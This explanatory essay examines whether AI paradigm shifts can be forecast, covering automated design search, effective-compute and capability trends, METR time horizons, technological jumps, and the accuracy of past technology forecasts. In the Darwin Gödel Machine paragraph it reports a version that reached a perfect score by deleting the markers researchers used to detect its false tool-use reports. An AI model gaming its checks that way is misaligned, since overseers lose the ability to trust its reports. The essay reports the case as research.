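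AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to code, so it starts from a great deal of human knowledge. Code can express any design that runs on a computer, which makes AlphaEvolve's search space practically unlimited, but its tests are much narrower. At Google, it sped up an important calculation in training the Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by about 1%. Genewein and colleagues also credit it with improvements to chip circuits that have gone into production. These gains make the current design more efficient without changing its principles.

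ASI-ARCH worked on a more basic part of the design. It ran 1,773 experiments, using about 20,000 GPU hours. It started from DeltaNet, a fixed-memory method closely related to the Kimi Delta Attention in Kimi K3, and all its discoveries belonged to that family. The largest networks it tested had about 340 million parameters, while K3 is more than 8,000 times as large. Many improvements to small networks disappear in large ones, so perhaps few of its 106 successes would matter to a leading developer.

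Of the six systems, DiscoRL came closest to finding something that people had not defined. Agents in reinforcement learning usually predict quantities that researchers have chosen, such as total future reward. DiscoRL's agents also produce lists of numbers with no assigned meaning, and the rule it discovers determines what the agents learn to predict with them. The researchers later found that some of these numbers changed sharply just before a large reward or before the agent became more or less certain about what to do. The search had found useful quantities that no one had specified, although people had decided that there would be agents, rewards and lists of numbers.

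The Darwin Gödel Machine resembles Eliezer Yudkowsky's seed AI because it improves by editing readable code. It can change its tools and working methods, but the language model it relies on for most of its reasoning stays the same. It also showed how a search can exploit a flawed scoring method. In one experiment, the researchers wanted it to stop falsely reporting that it had used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false reports.

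The way a search scores candidates can keep it from finding designs that are within its search space. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this in 2011 using simulated robots in a maze full of dead ends. When they rewarded robots for getting close to the exit, the search found a way out in only 3 of 40 attempts, because robots kept getting stuck behind walls near the goal. When they rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new, it succeeded in 39. A search that accepts only AI designs that beat current ones on existing tests could similarly miss a design whose early versions perform worse. But rewarding novelty still requires a definition of "new". Lehman and Stanley based theirs on the robot's final position, and for AI designs someone would again have to choose which dimensions matter.

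Mabrok proposes similar remedies for science as a whole, such as adding some randomness and maintaining a varied population of approaches. He thinks AI that learned from existing science can escape that science's assumptions, but warns that it could also entrench them.

Automated search can therefore produce a design before anyone has thought of it. People could adopt the resulting system because it works and understand its central idea only later, if at all. This doesn't contradict the arguments of Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre, because nobody would have predicted the design. People would have to run the search to find out what it would produce.

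### How much AI research AI now does

General-purpose AI agents now do much of the everyday work of AI development, and whether they could find a new design depends partly on how independently they work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported figures that Google DeepMind published in October 2026. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, and its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate.

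A simple calculation suggests why the effect might be small. Suppose every code change used to take the same amount of human time, and now 12% take none while the rest take as long as before. The same people could then make about 14% more changes (1/0.88 ≈ 1.14). In reality, only steering a change probably takes a person less time than writing it. Writing code is also just one part of research, along with waiting for experiments to finish and deciding what to try.

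Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the company, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later. In an interview that The News International reported in November 2026, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. In October, the company had attributed one Gemini 4 model's unusually good results to more computing power and investment.

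Both accounts could be true, because AI can improve its successors without writing code unaided. Genewein and colleagues think AI systems plausibly already do this by producing better training data. AI could also be contributing even though the rate of progress is steady, if progress would otherwise have slowed. But Kavukcuoglu was describing his own company's products in an interview, and the October figures are better evidence of how much of the work still depends on people.

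Neither source shows how often AI proposes a new design. The 88% covers everything from correcting a small mistake to choosing a project's direction, and a paradigm shift is more likely to begin with the choice of direction. Genewein and colleagues report that most efficiency gains in AI algorithms have come from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Agents that make small changes quickly could therefore speed up progress considerably without replacing the current design.

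AI has produced original ideas in other fields, such as the algorithm an Anthropic model found for refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That problem had a precise goal, and a computer could check the proof. A new AI design is much harder to check, because its advantages may appear only at a scale that few organisations can afford to test. An agent might already have suggested a better design than the transformer, and its developers would not know unless they paid to train it.

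## Can trends be projected without knowing which design will carry them?

Forecasters can project the performance of future systems without predicting the next design. They choose a measure, such as calculations per second, plot how it has risen over the years, and extend the line, regardless of which machines produced it. This can help answer two of the four questions about a future design, namely what it will be able to do and when. The projection doesn't show how the design will work. It also doesn't show whether a new design will appear at all, because steady improvement of the old one could produce the same line.

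### Envelope curves

A single technology usually improves slowly while engineers learn to make it work, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears some limit, so its performance follows an S-shaped curve. In the 1960s the physicist Robert Ayres argued that forecasters should look instead at the *envelope curve*, the line that touches the tops of successive S-shaped curves. The envelope may keep rising steadily even though every curve beneath it flattens. Erich Jantsch described the method in a survey for the OECD in 1967, and Joseph Martino taught it in a widely used textbook.

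Computing is the standard example.

| Machine | Year | Main switching part | Operations a second |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Harvard Mark I | 1944 | Relays | 3 |
| ENIAC | 1945 | Valves (vacuum tubes) | 5,000 |
| IBM 7090 | 1959 | Transistors | 229,000 |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | Integrated circuits | 160,000,000 |

A relay has to move a metal contact, which takes thousandths of a second. Valves have no moving parts, but they run hot and burn out, and ENIAC had about 18,000 of them. Transistors are smaller and cooler, but engineers had to wire them together one at a time until integrated circuits put many on a single chip.

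From the Mark I to the Cray-1, computer speed rose by a factor of about 53 million in 32 years, or 1.74 a year. Extending that rate to 2022 would have given about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Frontier, the fastest publicly ranked machine that year, reached about 1.1 × 10¹⁸, so the forecast would have been about five years too early. That is a good result over 46 years, and it would not have required knowing that Frontier would link tens of thousands of graphics processors. But part of the rise came from bigger budgets, as Frontier cost more than ten times as much as a Cray-1, even after adjusting for inflation.

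The method assumes that a successor arrives in time. Suppose each technology can reach 100 times the performance of the last, and a new one normally takes over every ten years. If one successor is ten years late, performance will be a hundredth of what the envelope predicts. Engineers look harder for a replacement when the old technology stalls, but they may not find one. In an ancient example from *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), Egyptian builders raised the record height for a structure to 146.5 metres within about a century, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

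### Effective compute

The most common projection of this kind for AI uses *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same test score with a third of the computation, effective compute triples without any new chips. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates:

1.5 (computation per dollar) × 2.5 (spending on hardware) × 3 (efficiency of algorithms) = 11.25.

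They round this down to 10, which would mean ten-billion-fold growth in a decade. They call the figure conservative but warn that the uncertainty in each factor compounds. If one yearly rate is twice their estimate, the result after ten years is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as large.

| Assumption | Growth in a year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 | 11.25 | 32 billion |
| Algorithms improve 6 times a year | 22.5 | 33 trillion |
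| Spending stops growing | 4.5 | 3.4 million |
| Spending stops growing, and algorithms improve only 2 times a year | 3 | 59,000 |

The sixfold rate for algorithms comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Some estimates are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate at 16- to 60-fold a year, but it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls, and matching a level is easier than reaching it first.

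Spending is the factor most certain to slow down. If it started at $100 billion a year and grew 2.5-fold annually, it would reach about $950 trillion a year after ten years, roughly eight times what the world now produces. Genewein and colleagues therefore also give a projection that leaves out spending growth. They estimate that better chips and algorithms alone would cut the cost of a fixed AI task to a quarter or less each year, so a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. This projection is safer because it concerns tasks AI can already do.

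The three rates also depend on one another, which multiplying them ignores. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs, the recurrent networks it replaced, grew with computation. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations, 28 times at 10¹⁷ and, by extrapolation, 91 times at the scale researchers used in 2017. So if spending stalls, the measured gain from algorithms should shrink as well.

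Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the correction is small when companies compare models only a year apart. In his invented example, a year's gain from algorithms falls from about 3.3 times to 2.5 times if the company holds its computing power fixed. Compounded over a decade, that difference would still reduce the total gain about sixteenfold.

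An algorithm's gain is always measured against an older algorithm, and the transformer's gain could be a factor of 6 or 91 depending on the scale. The deeper problem for predicting unfamiliar designs is that if one does something transformers could not do with any amount of computation, its gain over them can't be expressed as a number.

Even a correct growth rate reveals little about what produced it. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. They caution that the balance may differ for large models, where much of the design work has gone into making huge training runs possible. Still, a forecaster who sees rapid "algorithmic progress" can't assume that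 anyone is finding better architectures.

### When algorithms matter more than chips

Many forecasts have relied on computing power because chip factories and data centres take years to build and are fairly easy to count. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, gives a reason to trust these forecasts less. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and he says outsiders have typically overestimated the figure.

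His claim fits the higher estimate of algorithmic progress better than the lower one. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 45% of the growth in Genewein and colleagues' calculation. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, their share rises to 58%. Even the sixfold estimate may be too low. Epoch AI derived it by comparing models' abilities with estimates of the computation used to train them, and if the newest models used less computation than estimated, better algorithms must account for more of their ability.

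Kaplan is describing his own company, which has published little of the underlying data, but he is in a position to know. If he is right, forecasts based only on computing power leave out the larger part of recent progress. That part is also harder to predict, because nobody can count next year's ideas the way they can count data centres under construction. Computing power still matters indirectly, since researchers need it to test their ideas, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

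### One scale for many tests

Effective compute is an input, and Genewein and colleagues say that steady exponential growth in it could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in ability. Forecasters therefore also need a measure of what AI systems can do. Single tests are poor for this purpose because, as Sarma and colleagues note, leading models often come close to the maximum score within two years of a test's release, after which the test can't distinguish between them.

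Ho and colleagues solve this by joining many tests together. They give each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and assume that the model's score on the test is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 120 and a hard one 150, with *a* equal to 0.1 for both. A model that scores 73% on the easy test has a capability of 130. Another that scores 50% on the hard test has a capability of 150, so the two models are 20 points apart even though they never took the same test. The method works only if enough other models have taken both tests to show how far apart in difficulty they are.

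Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores have no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places.

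The best score therefore rose 16 points in about 13 months, and at the same pace it would reach about 182 in October 2027. This forecast gives a score and a date, but it is hard to interpret. A score of 182 implies near-perfect results on most existing tests but doesn't show what else the model could do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

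### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same ones. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model is expected to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

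Progress has since been faster. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. The two figures roughly agree. Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about four and a half doublings, and the two models came out about 17 months apart, so the horizon doubled about every 3.8 months. Projecting at the seven-month rate would have given a horizon of only about ten hours.

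The individual time horizons are quite uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress, so it matters little for a forecast of dates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) points to a more difficult problem. For AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than those that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty climbs steadily. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both count as a tenfold gain.

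The time horizon is also more informative about some kinds of work than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, a job that calls for judgement, its staff considered none of them useful. An AI system that could invent a new design would need this kind of judgement, so the time horizon is a doubtful guide to when such a system will appear.

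### When the measure or the pace changes

A measure can suit one design and miss the most important feature of the next. Pretraining loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions of text, tracked progress well for years. But as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so anyone who followed only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

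Time horizons have a similar weakness. When METR updated its tasks and software in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that some older models, such as GPT-3, would have needed significant changes to the software that lets models use tools. That software assumes a certain kind of system, and a future design might fit it no better than GPT-3 did. A system that never stopped learning would not have a single score, since its results could change from month to month.

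The pace can also change while the measure stays the same. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures for 13 OpenAI models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Better data, more computation or a new architecture could each have caused the acceleration, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

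Not knowing the cause of a trend makes it harder to predict dates. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models emerged. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that this was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, and its models then took the lead. The industry's line follows whichever company has the best score at the time, and each company sped up once.

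People disagree about why Anthropic sped up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's guess that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic merely adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If AI is the main cause, the pace may keep increasing as the models improve, but if late adoption explains the speedup, the pace should stay at its new level. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

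### Sudden jumps

A new design could also suddenly raise performance far above the trend line. To find out how often this happens, the research project AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt technological change and gathered data on 38 trends. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many more years it would have taken to reach that record. For example, explosives became about four times as powerful for their weight over roughly a thousand years, reaching twice the power of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a level that would have taken some 5,600 more years to reach at the old exponential rate.

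Grace reports ten events that clearly jumped ahead by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, five that clearly jumped ahead by ten to a hundred years, and 48 that were less clear. Of the trends, 32% had at least one of the largest jumps, and those jumps supplied 14% of all progress on average. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so Grace treats the 32% as an upper bound for technology in general. In a separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. It supposes, for comparison, that only a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the figure to 8%.

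These rates are hard to apply to AI. Each trend had a large jump, worth a century of progress, about once in a thousand years, which suggests a chance of only 1% per decade. But most of the trends moved much more slowly than AI does. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a century of progress would be a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, which is absurd. Even a jump worth three years of AI progress would be a shock, and the study was not designed to count jumps of that size.

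The study shows that jumps and new designs often occur separately. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was not a new kind of weapon. Conversely, AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition. A paradigm shift in AI could therefore look like ordinary progress on a graph. When a jump comes, faster progress may follow. Of the fifteen trends whose growth rate changed sharply, fourteen had at least one such change that coincided with a jump.

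Some jumps were predictable. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but couldn't fly far enough to compete, so once they had the range, the record rose by years of gains in speed at once. In 1957 the first intercontinental missile could deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York in 24 minutes, down from about 14 hours. Grace thinks a careful observer could have foreseen this jump too. Rockets had been improving faster than aircraft, and any rocket with enough range had to travel extremely fast.

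A forecaster can look for the same pattern in AI by tracking known designs that still perform worse than the leading one but improve faster as they grow. This wouldn't work for a design nobody has thought of, since it has no results to plot.

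## How accurate have forecasts of technologies not yet invented been?

When an invention has no earlier versions to measure, forecasters have no trend to extend and must rely mostly on judgement. People have published thousands of such judgements, and several researchers have checked them. The accuracy rates they found range from 3% to 76%, largely because they chose different forecasts and defined success differently. They seldom separate forecasts of improvements to a known technology from forecasts of new kinds of device, although that comparison matters most for unfamiliar AI designs.

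### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade them. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains the grades: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good prediction that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for simply wrong, and 5 if the grader couldn't see what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the innovations passed, with an average grade of 2 or lower.

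The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. All of these extended technologies that existed in 1967. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for hours or days, hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for digging and mining, and cheap, effective missile defence. Nobody knew how to make people hibernate. The United States had already dug a huge crater with a nuclear explosive and tested missile interceptors, but these working prototypes did not guarantee that the technologies would become practical.

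About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in the other fields. Albright thinks this is because the underlying technologies were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. If he is right, Kahn and Wiener did best where they could extend a trend. Kay (1998) adds in *The future is not what it used to be* that extrapolating from the progress of the 1960s would have overestimated later progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

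Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree that 90 to 95% of these innovations were very likely. They called 25 "less likely" innovations on a separate list even bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the first hundred a probability above 83%. He cautions that nobody asked other experts about the same list in 1967, so we can't tell how difficult the forecasts were.

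*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), an older study, reached a similar overall result. Fewer than half of the predictions by Americans that Wise checked had come true or were coming true. Technical experts did little better than other people. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technical changes. H. G. Wells foresaw what atomic bombs would do without knowing how they would work, but Wise's result suggests that Wells's success was unusual, at least where "effects" includes the consequences for society.

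### Which methods did best

Carie Mullins and her colleagues carried out the largest of these studies for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that they extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing. But Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review of such studies, finds the Mullins study's model of random guessing unconvincing.

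The researchers counted a forecast as right if it missed the date of the event by no more than 30% of the time between making the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 was right if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. By this rule, about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were right, but only 14% of longer ones were, even though the rule allows longer forecasts a wider margin.

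*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine forecast features and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending numerical trends, were best at predicting when. The forecasts predicted events too early about as often as too late.

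One of the nine features was the maturity of the technology, for which the study found no significant effect. Testing maturity is about as close as any large study comes to comparing improvements with new kinds of device. But the study could have missed a real difference, and somebody had already described even the least mature technology in the sample.

Open Philanthropy later commissioned a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts Final Report*. It covers 769 forecasts from 17 documents, including some forecasts about population and the economy. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the results, partly because the study treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen. For example, it converts a forecast of the US population in 2000 into a forecast of the year when the population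 will first reach that figure, so a small error in the number can become an error of several years.

### Weapons for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found the most favourable result, an average grade of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer, and ten senior US Army scientists graded them. A forecast counted as entirely right if, by 2020, a technologically developed country had a fully tested system of the kind forecast, a company was selling one, or someone was using one, even experimentally. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

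Much of the difference between 76% and the earlier study's 14% comes from how the researchers scored dates. Suppose someone in 1996 predicted a certain kind of drone for 2020 and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this forecast as right because the drone existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong because the drone didn't appear within about seven years of 2020.

Some forecasts on the list also contradict each other. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another expected no such guns on aircraft or ground vehicles. Most of the 81 forecasts concern improvements to known weapons or new combinations of them, such as laser-guided tank shells and missiles that receive their targets from drones. Kott and Perconti sorted the forecasts by military purpose, not by how new the technology was. Their 76% figure is good evidence that experts can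 foresee where existing technologies are heading over 20 years, but little evidence about how well they can foresee new kinds of device.

### Two verdicts on the futurists

Two essays from 2022 reached nearly opposite conclusions about well-known futurists. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky asked the research group Arb to collect predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead, and the percentages exclude those that Arb graded as ambiguous or near misses.

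| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right | Share right, difficult predictions only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 40% |

Arb graded the difficulty of each prediction from 1 to 5, and "difficult" means a 4 or 5. Predictions graded 4 went beyond the trend or were oddly detailed, while those graded 5 had "no trend to go off". Predictions of new kinds of device should mostly be 5s, but the published figures combine the two grades. The three writers together did almost as well on difficult predictions as on the rest, although only 62 of the difficult ones were clearly right or wrong. Karnofsky concludes that thoughtful people can make non-obvious predictions decades ahead with a reasonable chance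 of being right.

In *Futurist predictions*, Luu checked people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found many of them too vague to grade. The accuracy scores for the others were 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku, 7% for the inventor Ray Kurzweil and 10% for the business speaker Patrick Dixon. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86%, but Luu got 7% by checking the list of predictions cited in an article that made this claim.

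Luu accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up. He argues that near misses should count as misses, and that Arb sometimes passed statements that predicted nothing, such as a series of questions Asimov had asked about computers in professional sport. Counting all 69 ambiguous predictions and near misses as wrong would lower the combined score only from 44% to 37%, so most of the gap between the two essays must come from which forecasters they chose and how strictly they read each prediction. Luu is convincing about the loose grading, but Karnofsky's main claim needs only some clear successes, and Asimov had several. In 1964, for example, he predicted that by 2014 people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books.

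Luu gave futurists credit even when a prediction came true for a different reason from the one they had given, so their scores would be lower still if he had also required the right mechanism. The people he found most accurate, including the engineer Steve Yegge at about 50%, knew their subjects in depth. This seems to conflict with Wise's finding that expertise hardly helped, but Luu chose these people from memory because he already thought they had predicted well, and many of their forecasts were only five or ten years ahead.

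Newer forecasts often come with probabilities, which makes them easier to judge, but few long-range ones have reached their target dates. Sarma and colleagues count this lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. One early result comes from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which people with excellent forecasting records gave a median probability of 2.3% that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts on the subject gave 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025. One such surprise doesn't prove that the probabilities were unreasonable, but it does show that improvements to a technology good forecasters already know can badly surprise them within three years.

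### Asking a panel of experts

The Delphi method is one of several that forecasters have developed to reduce surprises. RAND devised it for questions that only expert opinion could answer. As the National Research Council describes it, experts answer a questionnaire separately and give their reasons. The organisers return an anonymous summary, and the experts may then change their answers. The process repeats until the answers stop changing, the experts agree, or they have completed a set number of rounds. The group's forecast is the median answer. Anonymity keeps a forceful or famous member from dominating the others.

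The median of a group's forecasts can hide the opinion that would have warned of a surprise. Suppose seven experts estimate when a new kind of machine will work, and they answer 2030, 2045, 2050, 2050, 2055, 2060 and 2070. The median is 2050, and it would be the same if the expert who said 2030 had said 2049. She may know about an obscure experiment that the others have missed, but the forecast will stay at 2050 unless her reasons persuade them. She may also move towards the group in the next round of estimates. The National Research Council notes the concern that the search for agreement suppresses valuable information.

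Delphi seems to improve ordinary estimates. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 of 16 comparisons. Many of these experiments used questions with known answers, such as general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence about inventions. In a rare long-term test, a 1981 Delphi panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen by 2011 and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of these predictions were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well only about 5% of the time. But the panel was judging developments that somebody had already written down.

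### Scenarios and early signs

In scenario planning, people prepare for several futures instead of only the most likely one. They identify the uncertainties that matter most to them, combine the possible outcomes into a few consistent stories, and check how well their plans would work in each. Kahn helped develop the method. Its most famous success was at the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack's team described a sharp rise in oil prices before it happened in the 1973 crisis.

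The Shell story comes largely from people who took part. Scenarios are also hard to grade, because their writers do not say which one will happen, and they can distort judgement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in 2005 that after experts imagined several detailed futures, they often gave them probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Scenarios can still help a team find weaknesses in a plan, and Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of advanced AI this way. However, a team can test its plans only against futures its members have thought of.

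Other forecasters search for weak signals, early signs of change that few people have noticed. The management scholar Igor Ansoff popularised the idea in 1975. The best follow-up of such a search comes from environmental conservation. In 2009 William Sutherland and colleagues chose 15 little-known issues that might become important, and reviewed them ten years later. Five, including microplastic pollution and laboratory-grown meat, had become widely important, six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged. This is a respectable result, although several of the same people chose the issues and judged the outcomes. Firetail's *Looking back from the horizon* revisited six signals from the consultancy's own 2015 study of the future of chemistry. Neither review estimated what share of important changes the original search had missed.

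Two US defence agencies wanted more continuous forecasting and commissioned the National Research Council's 2009 and 2010 work on disruptive technologies. The council's committee proposed a permanent system that would collect evidence and update its forecasts. New Space Economy's *Forecasting Disruptive Technologies and Anticipating Disruptive Innovation* (2026) summarises the approach as watching for signals, signposts and tipping points. For a new type of battery, a signal might be a surprising laboratory result, a signpost might be the first car to use it, and a tipping point might be its price falling below that of existing batteries.

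The committee also examined existing systems and criticised one for relying entirely on experts, neglecting non-English sources, and offering only one view of the future. In its second report, from the National Academies, the committee observed that useful warnings existed before the attacks on Pearl Harbor and of September 11, but people did not act on them. More data will therefore not help if nobody recognises which information matters.

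The committee was designing a system rather than testing one, so its work does not show how many surprises such a system would catch. It also argued that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions, even if it is inaccurate. Better decisions are a sensible aim, but they are even harder to check than accuracy, because nobody can observe what people would have decided without the forecast.

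### Clarke's two failures

Arthur C. Clarke described two ways of wrongly dismissing a future technology in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In the first, which he called a *failure of nerve*, forecasters have the relevant facts but refuse to accept what follows from them. One of Clarke's examples is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued in the early 1900s that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could produce a practical machine for flying long distances. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 with a petrol engine, propellers and wings, all of which engineers already knew about.

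In a *failure of imagination*, the forecaster does not allow for the possibility of vital facts that are still undiscovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people would never learn what the stars were made of. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element leaves its own pattern of lines in light, which lets astronomers identify the elements in a star.

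Better analysis can correct a failure of nerve. Newcomb could have studied the gliders of his time and calculated how much power an engine would need. Comte could not have worked out what Kirchhoff and Bunsen would discover, but he could have avoided the word "never". However, dismissing an idea is often correct. Clarke's distinction does not cover forecasters who expect too much, such as Kahn and Wiener, who had plenty of nerve and imagination when they predicted human hibernation.

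### How scores can mislead

Vague forecasts are easier to judge correct than precise ones. RAND's 1964 Delphi panel expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, which a grader can call right or wrong depending on how they define "reliable". A 1972 forecast predicted that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was strictly wrong, but it was far more useful than the weather forecast.

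Even forecasts that seem clearly worded can be hard to grade. One forecast in Kott and Perconti's study was that a "combat air platform" would use tilting rotors. The US military had been flying a tilting-rotor aircraft, the V-22 Osprey, in war zones since 2007, but mainly to carry troops and supplies. Six of the Army scientists graded the forecast as half right and one as entirely wrong, presumably because they disagreed about whether a transport aircraft counts as a combat air platform.

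Knowing what happened can also bias graders. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who were told how a historical episode ended thought the ending had been more predictable than did people who weren't told. Someone grading an old forecast may similarly read a vague sentence as a description of the smartphone because smartphones now exist. Hindsight could also have affected Arb's difficulty grades by making correct predictions seem more obvious than they were. Forecasters can reduce these problems by stating in advance exactly what would count as success.

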